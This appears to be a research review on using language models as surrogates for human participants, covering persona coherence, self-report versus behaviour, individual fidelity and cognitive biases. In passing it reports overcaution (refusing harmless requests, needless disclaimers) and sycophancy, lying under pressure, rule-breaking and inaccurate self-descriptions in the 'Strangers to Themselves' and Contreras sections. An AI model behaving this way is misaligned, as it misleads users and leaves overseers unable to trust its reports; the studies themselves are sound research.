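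The sycophancy result shows that a questionnaire can create the consistency between self-reports and behaviour that it appears to measure. One version of the questionnaire asked about relying on independent judgement, and the other asked about deferring to others when unsure. Models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just answered questions about. When they answered the questionnaire in a separate conversation, their self-reports stayed fairly similar but their behaviour changed.

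Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations, both at about 0.65. Qwen3-235B's correlation fell the most, from 0.72 to −0.14, so the exception in the first study is weak evidence that size alone produces coherence. Adding one of 30 character descriptions made the self-reports more stable between conversations but did not restore coherence in any of the nine models that had lost it.

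### Beliefs and actions in the trust game

A researcher could also ask a model in advance how its simulated people will behave, to catch problems before paying for a large simulation. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues tested this approach with the trust game in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025). The first player receives $10 and sends any part of it to the second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B played the first player, with personas that varied in age, education, politics, personality and other attributes.

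At the population level, the researchers asked each model how an attribute would affect trust or the amount sent, for example which age groups would send most. They compared the predicted order with the average amounts that 50 personas sent. The median rank correlation across attributes ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the way of asking. Correlations for single attributes varied much more. When asked about trust in general, Llama 3.1 70B put the age groups in exactly the reverse of the order that its simulation produced, but it predicted that order exactly when asked for dollar amounts.

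Some of this variation is probably chance, since 50 personas leave few in each age group and some attributes hardly affected the amounts. The models' errors about the size of effects are harder to explain by chance. When they predicted dollar amounts, all three overstated by more than 50 percentage points the share of the variation that openness explained.

Mannekote's team then added each model's beliefs to the role-playing prompt. The correlation between beliefs and behaviour rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the 8B model, but fell from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma. When the team slightly rearranged the beliefs, keeping a correlation of 0.80 with the original order, the behaviour of all three models correlated at 0.30 or less with the new order. This is a problem for social scientists who want to simulate a population in which, for example, older people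 are more generous than the model assumes.

At the individual level, one persona played up to six rounds against a partner who always returned $1, $3 or $5 if the money was available. The model forecast what the persona would send in each round, and the researchers measured the average error in dollars. The error mostly grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, although Llama 3.1 8B's error stayed level or fell slightly against the two more generous partners. The prompt described the partner's fixed behaviour, so the main thing left to predict was what the agent would do. However, people also find it harder to forecast over longer periods, and the study had no human players for comparison.

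### Latent Profiling step by step

Mooney and colleagues' method, Latent Profiling, extends this kind of test to conversations between agents. It has four steps.

1. The program builds a persona from age, gender, region, type of neighbourhood and education. Some prompts add a stance, either mild ("You drink Pepsi") or strong. The combinations give 4,800 agents for each of nine topics, which range from soft drinks to immigration.
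2. Each agent privately rates its agreement with a statement, such as "Taxes help to meet the needs of society", from 1 to 5. It also answers nine yes-or-no questions about how easily other people influence it. These answers are its latent profile.
3. The program pairs agents with different combinations of profiles. One asks the other about the statement, and they talk for up to five turns each.
4. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the latest turns and scores how far the two agents agree, from 1 to 5. The analysis uses the final score.

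The researchers compared the scores with six predictions from research on human attitudes and persuasion. They tested nine open models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, and give detailed results for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma.

The broad patterns resembled human behaviour. Average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs with identical ratings to 1.90 for pairs at opposite ends of the scale, and pairs with higher openness scores agreed more. The more detailed predictions mostly failed. Two agents who both strongly disliked something should have agreed as readily as two who both liked it, but they averaged 2.6, against 4.8. Telling both agents to hold a strong stance should have driven opposed pairs further apart, but it raised their agreement by 0.20 points, perhaps because post-training rewards agreeableness. Among opposed pairs, the agents with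 the lowest openness scores agreed most.

Five of the nine models passed the test on differences of opinion, and seven passed the broad test on openness. No more than one model passed any of the other four tests.

Some of these failures may be measurement errors. In one published conversation between two agents who dislike spring, one prefers fall and the other complains that spring is muddy. They plainly agree, but the judge, Qwen3-32B, gave them 2 out of 5 at every turn. Two agents who both opposed immigration scored 2 and then 1 for the rest of the conversation. The judge seems to have scored their agreement with the opening statement instead of with each other. It didn't always make this error, and gave a pair who both preferred mountains to beaches a 4 and then 5s. A few examples cannot show how common the error was, but it would specifically lower the scores of pairs who shared a dislike.

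The openness score also has a fault, which is that it counts every "yes" as openness. Two of the questions ask whether the agent is comfortable disagreeing with a friend and whether it stands firm under opposition, and a "yes" to either suggests an agent that is hard to sway. An agent that answers "no" to everything therefore gets the lowest possible score even though it has denied standing firm. This could help explain why the supposedly least open agents agreed so much. The increase in agreement after an instruction to hold a strong stance depends on neither fault, so it is stronger evidence of incoherence. However, no people went through the same survey and conversation, and the results are weak evidence about models much larger than 12 billion parameters.

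### Personas in action on 2026 models

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPersonaBench*, tested 20 models and versions of models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They gave each agent a profile with hundreds of details, then an everyday task that depended on one or a few of those details but didn't mention them. For example, an agent with a vegan persona had to choose dinner by picking dishes in a survey, chatting with an assistant that offered it salmon, and ordering on a mock restaurant website and in a desktop app. Code checked about four fifths of the results, for example by reading the ingredients of the final order, so the scores depend much less on a language model's judgement.

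Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 84.7 per cent of the 2,460 tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 82.9 per cent and Astra 82.1 per cent. The weakest model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, passed 50.5 per cent. Smaller models had particular trouble with tasks that involved several traits. GPT-6 Luna passed 74 per cent of the tasks with one trait but 46 per cent of those with several, while Astra's pass rate fell only from 84 to 81 per cent.

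Huang's team also compared six OpenAI models on 140 scenarios, each with the same persona and errand in all four versions. Astra passed the survey in 119 scenarios but failed 17 of those (14 per cent) in the app. It failed the survey in the other 21, and failed 11 of those (52 per cent) in the app. Astra's survey answers therefore partly predicted its actions, and these counts imply a correlation of about 0.34, but the answers were not a safe substitute for watching it act. Astra passed all four versions in only 64 per cent of the scenarios, and the older GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 38 per cent.

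Some of these mismatches have causes other than incoherence. The desktop app requires an agent to read a screen and click in the right place, so an agent with a vegan persona could order the wrong dish by misreading or misclicking. Variation between runs also contributes. Across three runs each of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the overall pass rates hardly changed, but results on individual chat tasks agreed only moderately, at about 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

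The choice of judge can also affect the results. In *MatrAIx* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged how well it and GPT-5.6 Sol expressed their personas over 400 trials each. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.2 per cent, and Opus scored about 12 points higher. In AgentPersonaBench, the same two models were less than three points apart. The tasks differed, so the larger gap doesn't prove that Opus favoured its own work, but it is a reason to prefer checks based on the contents of the shopping basket.

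The high scores in AgentPersonaBench seem to conflict with the finding in *The Personality Illusion* that an agreeable persona had little effect. The difference is probably due in part to newer models. The tests also differ in how closely the trait is tied to the behaviour. A vegan diet rules out particular dishes, while agreeableness doesn't determine whether someone changes their mind about a moral dilemma. Huang's team designed every task so that the trait would lead to a distinct choice. Human behaviour is likewise easier to predict from a specific intention than from a broad trait.

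A perfect score is also the wrong target for an agent that stands in for a person. Some people who call themselves vegan occasionally order fish, and a sociable person sometimes stays at home. AgentPersonaBench counts every such lapse as an error and has no human scores for comparison. If broad traits correlate with specific behaviour at only 0.20 in people, a simulated population that always acts on its traits will greatly exaggerate how much personality affects behaviour.

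### When a model describes itself

Agents that do practical work often have no persona, so their users may want to know how far to trust the model's description of its own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured what models did in nine existing tests of behaviour such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules. They then asked the models to predict how often they would behave in these ways. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, across school and university subjects. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never do so in any subject.

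Across all the tests, the average correlation between the models' predictions about themselves and their actual behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models were given the exact questions. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted each model's behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The predictions seem to reflect general assumptions about how AI systems behave, with little information specific to each model. The models' estimates of harmful behaviour were also about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI in general.

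The frontier models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did not describe themselves detectably better than the smaller models, though the results are uncertain enough that a modest improvement is possible. Some of the frontier models behaved so uniformly on the tests with tools that there was no variation to predict.

Language models can describe their own behaviour inaccurately even on questionnaires designed for them. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding needless disclaimers. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their answers were very stable, but the average correlation with 151 people's ratings of their actual responses was only 0.09. The highest was 0.40, for wordiness. On a scale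 for helpful, engaged answers, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language model judges and at 0.18 with ratings by people. That difference is uncertain with only 25 models, but relying on automated judges would have made these self-reports seem fairly accurate.

Language models can state consistent preferences that do not guide how they act. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, chose between pairs of outcomes. A single ranking for each model and subject predicted 94 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back for testing, but the preferences failed to work as incentives. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in one-off questions than in strategic games.

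An agent's statement just before it acts can be a better guide to what it will do. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) studied Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Reasoner playing poker. Their moves matched the conclusions they had just stated, but there was a mismatch between their reasoning and those conclusions. A user may therefore be able to tell from an agent's final plan what it is about to do, even if the reasoning before the plan supports a different move.

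## Differences between people that agents fail to reproduce

A surrogate can answer consistently, and act as it says it will, without resembling the person it represents. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) distinguish three levels of resemblance, or fidelity. A surrogate has item-mean fidelity if its average answer to a question matches the average human answer (the item mean). It has distributional fidelity if its answers also spread around that average as people's answers do. Individual fidelity is stricter and requires each prediction to differ from the item mean in the same way as the answer of the particular person the surrogate represents.

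Suppose four people rate their worry about crime from 1 to 7. The table compares their answers with three invented sets of predictions.

| Person | Actual answer | Perfect predictions | The same predictions, shuffled | Item mean for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Carla | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Dev | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average error | | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

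Shuffling does not change the average or the spread, so a researcher who checked only those would not notice a problem. But the shuffled predictions no longer contain any information about who is worried, and their correlation with the actual answers is zero. Judging surrogates by their average error can also mislead. As the last column shows, predicting 4 for everyone gives a smaller error than the shuffled predictions, even though it ignores every difference between these people and the shuffled predictions have the right spread.

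Ahn and his co-authors reviewed 52 empirical papers that support using surrogates. By their criteria, 35 tested only averages, 11 tested the distribution of answers, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. None of those six reported how well they would have scored by predicting each question's average answer for every participant.

### Splitting an answer into its parts

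People's answers contain some chance variation, which no surrogate could predict. To find out how much there is to predict, Ahn's team splits each answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The person signal is someone's stable tendency to answer above or below the item mean across questions. The person-by-item signal is the remaining stable part of their answers, such as a particular liking for what a question asks about. Noise is whatever changes when the same person answers again.

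For example, suppose people rate their enjoyment of jazz from 0 to 100, with an average of 50, and Maria answers 80, which is 30 points above the item mean. She averages 5 points above the item mean across all questions, and her particular fondness for jazz adds 19. The other 6 points are noise, perhaps because she heard a good record that morning. If the noise a month later is −3, she will answer 50 + 5 + 19 − 3 = 71.

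A single answer does not reveal these numbers, but researchers can estimate how much each part contributes across a population if many people answer the same questions twice. The noise on one occasion has nothing to do with the noise on the other, so only the stable parts make the two sets of deviations agree. The correlation between them is therefore

r = stable variance / (stable variance + noise variance)

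The repeated answers come from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia et al., 2025), a dataset for building digital twins, surrogates that each imitate one real person. In four rounds, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, which took each participant almost two and a half hours in total. The last round repeated some of the earlier questions. Ahn's team used 49 of these repeated questions, typically answered about four weeks apart.

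The correlation was 0.612, so 61.2 per cent of the variance in people's deviations was stable and the rest was noise. Of the stable 61.2 percentage points, 54.8 came from the person-by-item signal and only 6.4 from the person signal. People differ consistently, but mostly in how they respond to particular questions, so a general description of Maria as enthusiastic would not reveal much about her answer on jazz.

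### How much surrogates predict

Ahn and his colleagues then tested predictions from four projects. The first was Twin-2K-500 itself. The second was *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, for which Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, together called the megastudy. These studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The third was *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, for which Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled the SocSci210 dataset from 210 experiments with about 400,000 participants. The fourth was the work by Argyle's group, who used GPT-3 to make predictions for respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES).

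In the table, an accuracy of 100 means exact agreement, and the spread is the standard deviation of the surrogate's answers to a typical question, as a percentage of the human standard deviation. The last column gives the share of the variance in people's deviations from the item mean that the predictions explain. The researchers calculated it by subtracting the item mean from both the predictions and the real answers, then squaring the correlation between the results.

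| Dataset and model | Surrogate's accuracy | Accuracy of the item mean | Spread (% of human) | Deviations explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 63 | 4.4 |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 58 | 5.3 |
| SocSci210, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 49 | 1.8 |
| ANES, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 99 | 10.8 |

The item mean scored higher than the surrogate in all four datasets. The comparison favours the item mean in one respect, because it comes from other participants' real answers to the same question. A researcher who already had those answers would have little need for a surrogate to find the average. But the item mean still shows that a score of about 75 out of 100 requires no knowledge of the individual.

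This explains why two evaluations of the same kind of twin reached opposite conclusions. Toubia's team reported that its twins were 88 per cent as accurate as people were at reproducing their own earlier answers. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the test, the twins scored 89 per cent, but predicting the item mean (the average answer to each question) for everyone scored 93 per cent. Peng's team measured how well the twins' answers correlated with people's answers across individuals for each question, which predicting the item mean cannot improve, and found an average correlation of only 0.20.

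High correlations are easier to achieve when they are calculated across questions. Almost everyone agrees more strongly with certain statements than with others, so the item means will correlate with nearly anyone's answers. In the megastudy, these correlations averaged 0.35 for the twins and 0.42 for the item means.

Noise in people's answers does not account for the low figures in the last column. In Twin-2K-500, a predictor that knew every person's stable signal exactly would explain 61.2 per cent of the variance, while the surrogate explained 5.3 per cent. A participant's own earlier answer, which is also noisy, would explain about 37 per cent. Earlier answers recovered 58 per cent of the person-by-item signal, and the surrogate recovered about 10 per cent.

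The small part that the surrogates predict is not due to chance. When Ahn's team reassigned the megastudy's predictions to the wrong participants 10,000 times, as in the shuffled column above, the share explained never exceeded 0.04 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent for the correct pairing.

The differences that agents do reproduce are also concentrated in certain questions. In the ANES data, GPT-3 explained 19 per cent of the variance in party identification and 21 per cent in ideology, but almost none in patriotism. In Twin-2K-500, the surrogate recovered roughly a quarter of the person-by-item signal on ten questions about policies that the participants supported, and less than a hundredth on 29 questions unrelated to those policies. This signal made up a similar share of the variance in deviations in both sets, at 56 and 50 per cent respectively. Someone's politics suggests a good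 deal about their views on policy, but a typical persona may contain nothing relevant to other questions.

### Richer personas and fine-tuning

One possible remedy is to tell the model more about each person. Peng's team tested this by giving GPT-4.1 several different amounts of information, at a temperature of 0.7.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
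| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No description of the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The model achieved most of its above-chance accuracy without any information about the person. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, likewise found that a model without a persona gets many survey questions right, because those questions have a common answer that the model can guess.

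Hundreds of extra answers improved the correlation, though accuracy barely changed. Peng and colleagues explain this with two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built only from demographics might answer 3 for both people, while twins built with the extra answers might answer 3 and 5. The average error is one point in both cases, but only the second pair of answers shows who feels less in control. The extra information would help somewhat if a researcher wants to rank people, though a correlation of 0.20 is still weak.

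With the full personas, the newer models GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro explained between 2.2 and 3.4 per cent of the deviations in this test, less than GPT-4.1 did at temperature zero.

The personas contain more information than the language models extracted. Ahn's team trained a simple statistical model, ridge regression, on the same records and on other participants' answers to the question being predicted. It explained 9 per cent of the deviations in the megastudy and 15 per cent in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models. The regression could learn from real answers how each trait relates to the question, while the language models had to infer this without them. But the regression still left most of the stable signal unexplained, so the records probably lack much of the information needed to predict the deviations.

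Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples, can make a model's answers vary more while matching the differences between actual people less closely. After Peng's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions in the megastudy rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread. But the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the variance, and the average gap between its item means and the human ones grew from 9 to 20 points on a 100-point scale. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini also varied its answers more but recovered less of this signal in Twin-2K-500, which fell from 5.7 to 0.5 percentage points.

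Kolluri's team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on SocSci210 and brought its predictions 26 per cent closer to the distribution of human answers in studies it had not seen. Ahn's team tested whether two versions of the model could also predict how individuals differ. The better version explained 1.8 per cent of these differences in unseen studies, about the same as GPT-4o mini without fine-tuning. The other explained 7.6 per cent in the studies it was trained on but 0.7 per cent in new ones, so what it had learned about individual differences barely transferred.

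### Interviews with 1,000 people

The best evidence that a surrogate can capture an individual comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, using questions from a sociological project that ranged from the person's life story to their views on race and policing. To create each agent, the program put that person's whole transcript in the prompt and told the model to imitate them.

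The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. The agents, run on GPT-4o, matched their human counterparts' answers 68.9 per cent of the time, while people repeated their own answers 81.3 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 85 per cent. This makes the test fairer because agents aren't penalised for failing to predict answers that people would not have repeated.

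But normalised accuracy does not show how much an agent's answers depend on information about the particular person it simulates. Anthis and colleagues, who favour simulations, pointed out that an agent can do far better than chance by giving the most common answers to typical survey questions. Park's team has since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, after removing 27 survey questions that closely resembled ones in the interview, and compared the agents' scores with the score from giving the most common answers. The last column of the table gives each score divided by the human retest figure.

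| Source of the prediction | Answers matched (%) | Normalised accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3 | 75 |
| Demographic persona | 60.4 | 76 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8 | 92 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5 | 100 |

A prediction that treats everyone alike therefore has a normalised accuracy of 75 per cent, and the demographic personas hardly improved on it. The interviews closed half the gap between this baseline and people's own consistency, and interviews combined with survey answers closed two thirds. This considerable gain qualifies Ahn's conclusion that richer personas fail to recover most individual differences.

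The better model cannot be the whole explanation, because Opus 5.5 gained almost nothing from demographics alone. The information in the prompt was also more closely related to the questions. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For instance, a model can infer that a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. The combined agents also saw a participant's other answers to the same survey, which may have included several on a closely related subject.

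The advantage disappeared when the task was further from the interview. The same participants played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' average error was between 0.27 and 0.29, whatever the prompt contained. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The two-hour interview about each person's life and opinions did not help the model predict their choices in these games. This fits Ahn's finding that surrogates recover individual differences mainly on questions related to what the persona records.

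Park's team also fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the participants' responses, and it matched 75.2 per cent of the survey answers. Because its training covered the same survey, this result doesn't contradict the poor results of other fine-tuned models on new studies. Three of the researchers have founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, although they collected the data first.

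### Flattened groups

A model given few details about a person beyond their age, race and politics can do little more than give an answer typical of such people. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked four models to answer nine questions as members of 16 demographic groups, and compared the results with the answers of 3,200 people. The models misportrayed the groups by giving answers unlike those of actual members, and flattened them by making the members too similar. One likely cause is that most text isn't labelled with who wrote it, so a model can easily confuse what a group's members write with what outsiders write about them.

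Flattening can be hard to detect from the overall spread of answers, because the total variance is the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between their averages. If a simulation makes the members of each group too similar and the groups too different from each other, the two errors partly cancel. The total may then look about right even if every simulated person conforms to their group's stereotype.

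Surrogates seem to exaggerate differences between groups. In the Opus 5.5 version of Park's study, the average correlation between people's attitudes and their political ideology was 0.26. It was 0.57 for the demographic personas and 0.38 for agents given interviews and survey answers. In a chapter of its report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, describes digital twins that also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal.

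Adding personal details does not always make agents reproduce the differences between people. Peng's team found that twins given hundreds of a person's answers were still closer to twins given only demographics than to the person. They differed from the demographic twins by an average of 13 per cent of the scale and from the person by 25 per cent, though some of the larger gap is unavoidable because human answers contain noise. Park's most detailed agents did better, agreeing slightly more often with the real person than with the demographic prediction.

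The errors are larger for some groups than for others. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, the main part of the Pew report, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that twins were especially unreliable for Republicans and Black adults. In the megastudy, twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

Such gaps can arise because some groups repeat their own answers less consistently than others. When Park's team used demographic personas, accuracy differed by 7.9 percentage points between the best and worst predicted ideological groups, and richer agents reduced the gap to 5.2 points. People's own consistency over two weeks also varied by 5.2 points between these groups, so the remaining difference may have little to do with the model.

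Flattening matters most to researchers who study a group because its members disagree. If a health agency tests a leaflet on simulated elderly patients, it may see one typical reaction repeatedly and miss the minority who would misread the dosing instructions.

### Studies that need only averages

Ahn et al. accept that a study estimating a population average needs only item-mean fidelity, and that a study of how opinion is distributed does not need to match each answer to the right person. By this reasoning, poor individual fidelity is a serious fault in a twin that negotiates on someone's behalf, but may be irrelevant to an opinion poll.

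The average still has to be right. In the megastudy, questions with higher human averages usually had higher simulated averages, with a correlation of 0.77, but the twins' averages differed from people's by a mean of 0.35 standard deviations. Peng's team calculates that this is about as imprecise as asking ten people chosen at random. A survey that small would be cheap to run. The Pew researchers also conclude that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly.

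Surrogates do better at predicting the results of experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. The predicted effects of 476 treatments correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. One reason may be that a treatment's effect is the difference between two averages. If a surrogate's answers are eight points too high both with and without the treatment, the errors cancel out.

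A high correlation between simulated and human effects shows that agents can predict which treatments have larger effects, but not that they predict the sizes accurately. Park's team simulated five experiments. With GPT-4o, the demographic agents' effects correlated with the human effects at 0.93, and with Opus 5.5, the effects for agents given interviews and survey answers correlated at 0.92. But with Opus 5.5, the demographic agents overstated the effects by a typical factor of 8.2, and the agents given interviews and survey answers overstated them by a factor of 4.9.

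Part of this inflation comes from the narrow spread of simulated answers. Researchers usually express an effect as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so a five-point difference is an effect of 0.25 if the standard deviation is 20, but 0.5 if it is 10. Even a study that compares only averages can therefore depend on whether simulated answers vary as much as real ones. But the narrow spread probably explains only a small part of the inflation. On the General Social Survey, the demographic agents' answers had 70 per cent of the human spread, which would inflate an effect by a factor of only 1.4. The rest of the inflation suggests that simulated people react to experimental treatments much more strongly than real people do.

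A simulation that overstates the size of an effect would mislead anyone who used it to plan a real experiment. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its size. For example, if a simulation overstates the effect by a factor of 4.9, a researcher who relies on it could recruit 100 people for an experiment that needs about 2,400.

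## When a model's answer counts as a cognitive bias

So far, the goal for a surrogate has been to answer as people do. Judging whether an answer is biased instead requires a standard of good reasoning, which people often fail to meet.

Researchers can set the standard by using questions with a correct answer. They can also write two versions of a problem that differ only in an irrelevant detail, and count any systematic difference between the answers as bias. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark covering 11 kinds of bias, combines the two methods. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, uses only paired versions. This method works even when nobody knows the right answer, but the detail that differs must be irrelevant, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it is.

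### Four classic experiments

Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to shift toward an irrelevant number. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Psychologists measure the strength of the effect with an anchoring index, the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors. Here it is 20/55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means people ignored the anchors, and 1 means their estimates moved as far apart as the anchors did.

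A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by describing the same outcomes in different words. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. About 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the researchers told another group that 400 people would die under the same option, 22 per cent chose it.

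The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. In a 1985 study, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people whether a company should spend its last research money on an aeroplane when a competitor already sold a better one. About 85 per cent said yes if the project was nearly complete, compared with about 17 per cent if the company had not yet started. Money already spent is gone whether or not the company continues, so by the usual economic standard only future costs and benefits should count.

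Conformity is changing one's answer to match other people's. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The task was easy, but when several actors gave the same wrong answer first, participants went along with them about a third of the time.

Following other people is not always an error. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) uses a distinction that two psychologists drew in 1955 between informational influence, where a person treats other people's answers as evidence, and normative influence, where a person goes along with the group to fit in. Treating other people's answers as evidence is often sensible, but in his conformity experiments Asch made the lines so easy to compare that the group's answer was poor evidence.

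### Errors, human-like errors and their causes

Calling a model biased may mean only that it makes errors. It may also mean that the model errs in the same direction as people and to a similar degree, or that it errs for the same reason they do. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

Kraishan found that a detail that biases people can move a model's answers in the opposite direction. He gave 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases, to seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and versions of DeepSeek and Qwen3. Each scenario had a version with a biasing detail and one without. His score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the detail moves answers in the human direction. The average score was 0.16 for anchoring but −0.34 for framing. An auditor who looked only for the human effect might conclude that framing had no effect on the models.

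The average score for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, was −0.59, but results varied widely across the five scenarios. Kraishan points out that someone who maximised the average payoff would also get a negative score on these choices. If so, the two versions of each scenario were not equivalent, and a shift between them is not necessarily an error.

Showing that a model errs for the same reason as people is harder still. A manager may keep spending on a failing project out of pride and fear of regret, while a model might recommend further spending because its training texts contain many stories in which perseverance succeeds. Their answers on a questionnaire could be identical even though the errors call for different remedies. Handing the decision to a colleague with no stake in the project may help if the cause is pride, but a researcher could not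 reliably test that remedy on models standing in for managers if the models' errors have another cause.

### Rival explanations for a human-like answer

If a model has a stable bias, the effect should appear in unfamiliar problems and without any hint about what the researcher is looking for. A biased answer on a classic test can have other causes.

Contamination is the presence of a test or its known result in the model's training data. Textbooks and websites describe the classic experiments and their results in detail. For this reason, Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, repeated the United Nations question on six small, older models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, but left it out of the totals, which used less familiar questions and anchors. Changing the payoffs of a famous game, as Zhang and Sarkar did with the 11-20 game, serves the same purpose.

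Recent models often recognise an experiment from its instructions. In *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 published simulations, six models including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 correctly inferred the study's aim in 65.2 per cent of cases. Older models such as GPT-4o did so in 50.8 per cent of cases in a pilot that covered only 39 papers. A model that can identify an experiment when asked was not necessarily influenced by that knowledge when it took part.

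In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether reading about a bias can make a language model show it. They offered GPT-4o a series of coin tosses with a possible win of $6 and a possible loss of between $2 and $10. They used the bets it accepted to estimate the ratio of the weight it gave a loss to the weight it gave an equal gain. The estimated ratio was 1.09 when the prompt contained only the bets. It rose to 1.79 when the prompt included the abstract of a paper that reported a human average of 1.96, and fell to 1.04 with an abstract that reported 1.07. The ratio for Qwen2.5-72B changed much less, from 1.05 with the second abstract to 1.17 with the first.

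However, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information in the abstract, so they may have been following that instruction. In another experiment without that instruction, both models still became more loss-averse after reading that most participants in a study were loss-averse. The effect was about the same whether the study had 43 participants or 10,583. The prompts included the human results, so these experiments show that models copy a bias they have just read about. This is weaker evidence that models copy biases from their training data.

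A model may also show a bias because the prompt contains cues to the expected answer. Psychologists call these cues demand characteristics and worry about them in human studies too. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test on more than 12,000 people in which stating the hypothesis did not change the results. Language models may be more vulnerable, since developers train them to follow prompts. In the PIMMUR audit, the six models classified 50.6 per cent of the simulation prompts as steering agents unnecessarily. These classifications agreed only moderately with a human check, but some cases were clear, such as a prompt that told agents to show confirmation bias.

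The auditors also rebuilt an experiment on herd behaviour. In the original, the model was told how many other agents had chosen each answer. In the new version, it had to infer their opinions from a discussion, and it switched to the majority's answer less often. The auditors argue that the original design revealed its purpose to the model. But opinions scattered through a discussion are also harder to count, which could reduce herding even if the model had not detected that it was in an experiment.

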